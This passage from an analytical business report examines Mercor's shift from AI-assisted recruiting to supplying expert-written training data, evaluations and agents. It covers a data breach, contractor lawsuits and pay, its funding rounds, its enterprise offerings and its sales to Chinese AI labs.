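The labs worried more about exposure of their training methods. Fortune (2026) noted unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Mercor said that the effect on customer information was very limited and that every frontier lab had since increased its work with the company. Meta had still not returned by July, according to 茄子, so Mercor's claim presumably excluded Meta. Revenue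 rose after March, which suggests that most large customers stayed.

### Contractors' complaints

By late April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some claims concerned how it monitored workers. On some hourly projects, Mercor uses software that takes regular screenshots of a contractor's computer. Under its stated policy, a person must review the screenshots and their context before the company deducts any hours.

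Contractors also complained about projects ending suddenly and about lower pay. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which involved short videos for Meta. Zhou reports that contractors told Forbes the project's Slack workspace had once held more than 5,000 people. Some who had earned $21 an hour received invitations to another project, Nova, at $16. A Mercor spokesperson called the reports inaccurate, and Foody later said that the company's recruitment and onboarding material had described Musen as temporary.

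Both rates are far below the $85 average, which suggests that Mercor ran large projects for generalists alongside its work with doctors and lawyers. Few contractors in either group seem to have earned a full-time income from Mercor. If it paid $14 million a week to 30,000 active contractors, each received about $470 a week on average, or five and a half hours' pay at $85 an hour.

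## How Mercor has described itself, and whether it changed business

AI developers provided about 90% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. Yet in September 2025, Foody still described the company as a recruiter. Mercor's description of itself in its funding announcements had already changed by then, and it changed further afterwards.

### Four funding announcements

After its seed round, Mercor raised money four times, in rounds that investors label Series A to Series D.

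| Announcement | Raised | Valuation | Customers it presented | What it offered them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, September 2024 | $30 million | $250 million | Technology companies and AI labs | Experts to hire |
| Series B, February 2025 | $100 million | $2 billion | AI developers for now, every sector later | Experts on contract |
| Series C, October 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | AI labs and "enterprises" | Expert knowledge for training models |
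| Series D, November 2026 | $750 million | $20 billion | Companies across the economy, as well as labs | Evaluations, post-training and simulated workplaces |

In the first of these, Mercor (2024) called itself an "AI hiring platform". It already listed the labs as customers, but it offered them people to hire, as it did its other customers. It did not mention the start-ups that had hired the first engineers it supplied.

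Five months later, in *Announcing Mercor's Series B*, Foody (2025) wrote that the company's "current focus" was "contracting experts to help advance the frontier of AI". He no longer described other technology companies as part of the present business, though he wrote that Mercor had its sights on every sector and wanted to match billions of people with their calling. He opened with Jeff Bezos, Walt Disney and Pope Francis, who all found their vocations after starting out in other jobs, which was an odd introduction to contract work on projects that may last only weeks.

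By October 2025, Mercor was describing its mission as teaching AI. Foody (2025), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, wrote that Mercor connected "human expertise with leading AI labs and enterprises", and that its experts trained models as teachers train students. He expected millions of people to spend the next decade at this "new category of work", showing an agent how to do a task once so that it could repeat the task a million times. The description no longer mentioned filling clients' vacancies. The new funding, though, was for a large talent network, better matching and faster delivery, all of which any recruiter would want.

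In November 2026 Foody wrote that big technology companies, developers of open models and the Fortune 500 were adopting what Mercor had built for the labs. He no longer mentioned matching. He still mentioned the experts, more than five million of them, but as the people who make the product.

### How the description lagged behind the business

On the day Mercor announced its Series B, Foody appeared on CNBC and spoke first about hiring. He said Mercor was training models to predict how well someone would do a job, and that hiring would almost certainly become completely automated in the near future. CNBC called Mercor a hiring start-up. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Led by 21-Year-Old Thiel Fellow Lands $2 Billion Valuation* (2025) did the same, and placed it in a crowded field with Rippling, HireVue and ZipRecruiter, which sell personnel software, video interviews and job advertising.

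Scale and Surge would have been better comparisons. Foody told Bloomberg that he expected $7 million in revenue that month, and probably very little of it came from the original hiring business. Foody described the change publicly in his own post. That month, the venture capital firm Emergence Capital also had a profile online that gave Mercor's focus as "human data" work, such as labelling and RLHF.

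In about autumn 2025, *Mercor careers*, the company's profile on Wellfound, a recruitment site for start-ups, still opened with the older claim about predicting job performance. It then explained that Mercor might recruit thousands of lawyers to design tests of a model's legal reasoning.

The lag has a few possible explanations. Foody could not name the labs, which made the main business awkward to discuss on television. The prediction claim also set Mercor apart from other data suppliers, and a company that might one day fill any job has a larger market to show investors than one that sells to a few AI labs. By November 2026 the press had caught up, and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) called Mercor an "artificial intelligence training data company".

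### The argument over "pivot"

Forbes's video report *AI's Next Job, Recruiting People to Train More AI* (2025) concluded that Mercor's main business had changed, "sort of". Foody objected to the word "pivot", start-up jargon for a change of product or market that keeps some of what the company has built. Forbes paraphrased him as saying that Mercor still saw itself as a recruiter, and explained that data labelling fitted the company's purpose of matching workers with companies but was not its long-term goal. He would not say how much of the business labelling represented. Contrary Research, by contrast, describes "a strategic pivot" from a recruiting marketplace to a supplier of expert services for AI developers.

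Foody has a good case, judging by Mercor's daily work. In January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), people still submitted an application and then took an AI interview tailored to their field, much as in 2024, and Mercor's staff reviewed the result. Mercor still found and paid the contractors, and it kept roughly the same share of the client's bill as in 2023. Hiremath's account to Quinn fits this view, since he said the labs had a hiring problem and Mercor already sold the solution. Foody also told Forbes that Mercor stood out from other data suppliers because its experts were highly skilled, which is an argument a recruiter would make.

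The early work for the labs also supports him. Emergence Capital wrote that Mercor differed from its rivals by letting companies and contractors work together directly. The lab set the tasks and supervised the people, as a start-up would with an engineer it had hired through Mercor. Mercor was still in the staffing business, though it was supplying a different kind of worker.

The change in Mercor's customers is one reason to call it a pivot. Its first clients were small companies that wanted engineers to work on their software and presumably hoped to keep the good ones. AI labs want rubrics, graded answers and test tasks, which they can use without keeping the people who wrote them. The workforce changed too. Mercor began by placing engineers from India, but a spokesperson told Fortune that 80% of the 30,000 contractors it hired in 2025 were based in the United States. Hiremath also saw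 a data supplier as Mercor's main rival. In the same Forbes report in which Foody rejected the word "pivot", Hiremath described Meta's deal with Scale as the moment when "your biggest competitor gets torpedoed overnight".

The most important change is that Mercor now answers for the quality of some of the work, as well as for the choice of people. A recruiter chooses a suitable person, and the client manages that person and checks the results. Mercor now also sells finished evaluations. On a page headed *Your agent is only as good as your evals*, it describes a six-week project for Ramp, a financial software company, in which finance experts turned expense, accounting and approval work into 160 tasks for testing AI agents. Ramp received a reusable test, and Mercor is responsible for fixing any rubric that rewards a wrong answer. In mid-2026 many customers still ran the work on their own platforms,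 so Mercor was selling both experts' labor and finished evaluations.

Foody's description therefore fits 2024 better than 2026. When Mercor first sold to the labs, it was selling the same service to new customers. The product changed later, as Mercor moved from supplying people to supplying tasks, tests and simulated software. This later work counts as matching workers with companies only under a definition so broad that a translation agency using freelancers would also be a recruiter.

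The claim that labelling was not the long-term goal has held up less well. Fourteen months after the Forbes report, Foody announced Mercor's largest funding round without proposing a return to recruiting. Writing evaluations still helps to train and test AI models, though Foody could fairly argue that it is a different job from labelling data.

### Selling to ordinary companies

In March 2026 Mercor launched a business for companies outside the AI industry. Mercor (2026) offered them feedback software that scores an AI agent's work and corrects its behaviour, along with datasets of completed tasks in fields such as law and accounting. By May, a page headed *Leverage human intelligence at the scale of AI* divided the offer into four:

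- **Build:** Mercor makes an agent that uses the client's own tools and has it in service within four to six weeks.
- **Hire:** Mercor finds and vets professionals and places them in the client's team within days.
- **Train:** The client supplies data from its operations to frontier labs and receives payment for it.
- **Evaluate:** Mercor tests whether existing models can do the client's work before the client buys one.

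Only the second of these resembles the business of 2023, and Foody left it out of the November announcement. Another Mercor page, *Enterprise AI meets human intelligence*, gives the example of an accounts department where six people deal with problem invoices about 5,200 times a year. Mercor offers that company an agent to do the work, where a recruiter would offer a seventh person. The "train" service turns ordinary companies into suppliers for the labs. Mercor is again selling to the kind of customer it started with, but it is mostly selling products it developed for AI developers, so the 2026 plan extends the data business.

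According to Riley, Mercor usually starts by building a benchmark around the client's own standards because, as Hiremath put it, a model can do well on public tests and still fail on one company's systems and policies. Post-training then targets the weaknesses the benchmark reveals. Foody argues that a company can start with an open model, which anyone may download and train further, and improve it for a fraction of what a frontier lab spends.

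Mercor published a demonstration in September. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16% to 27%. That is a large gain from fewer than 2,000 examples, but the model still failed nearly three times out of four, too often for a company to use it as an unsupervised agent.

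The $750 million round is meant to pay for more of this research and more simulated workplaces. Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom were among the investors. Some of the money went to employees who sold shares, and Riley notes that Mercor has not disclosed how much the company kept. Hiremath, by then co-chief executive with Foody, was building the enterprise business, according to Quinn.

Mercor has told investors that by 2028 it will earn more revenue from AI start-ups and large corporations combined than from developers of foundation models, 茄子 reports. It expects those developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Its fundraising documents list Ramp, the investment firm Blue Owl and the bank Citi as customers.

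The first two years of that forecast look the hardest. In the first half of 2026, model developers paid Mercor about ten times as much as all other customers combined. Even if their spending stopped growing, sales to other customers would have to rise tenfold by 2028, and then only double by 2030. Mercor has grown faster than that before, but by selling to a few labs with very large budgets. If each of Ramp's 160 tasks took ten hours of expert work at about $127 an hour, the project would have brought in roughly $200,000. Mercor would need about 5,500 projects like it to match a year of sales to model developers at the early 2026 rate. Mercor should earn more from each client by building agents and training models, so the plan probably depends on selling those services too.

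The profit forecast supports the same conclusion. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, it would keep more than half of its revenue after paying contractors and other direct costs. That would be hard for a recruiter to achieve, and easier for a company that sells software or sells the same dataset to several buyers.

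Mercor is also seeking more AI developers as customers. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win customers there, including Chinese developers. EconoTimes reports that, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Mercor appears to have already sold Alibaba simulated environments for software engineering. EconoTimes also cites a Forbes estimate that China's six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

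According to *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Kulikova, 2026), a Russian summary of Forbes reporting, Foody has confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but says they provide less than 1% of its revenue. The founders of micro1 and Scale criticized the sales, and Foody rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. At June's run rate, 1% would be $20 million a year, so Mercor could sell far more in China. But those customers would also be AI labs, so each sale would make it harder to bring the labs' share of revenue below a third.
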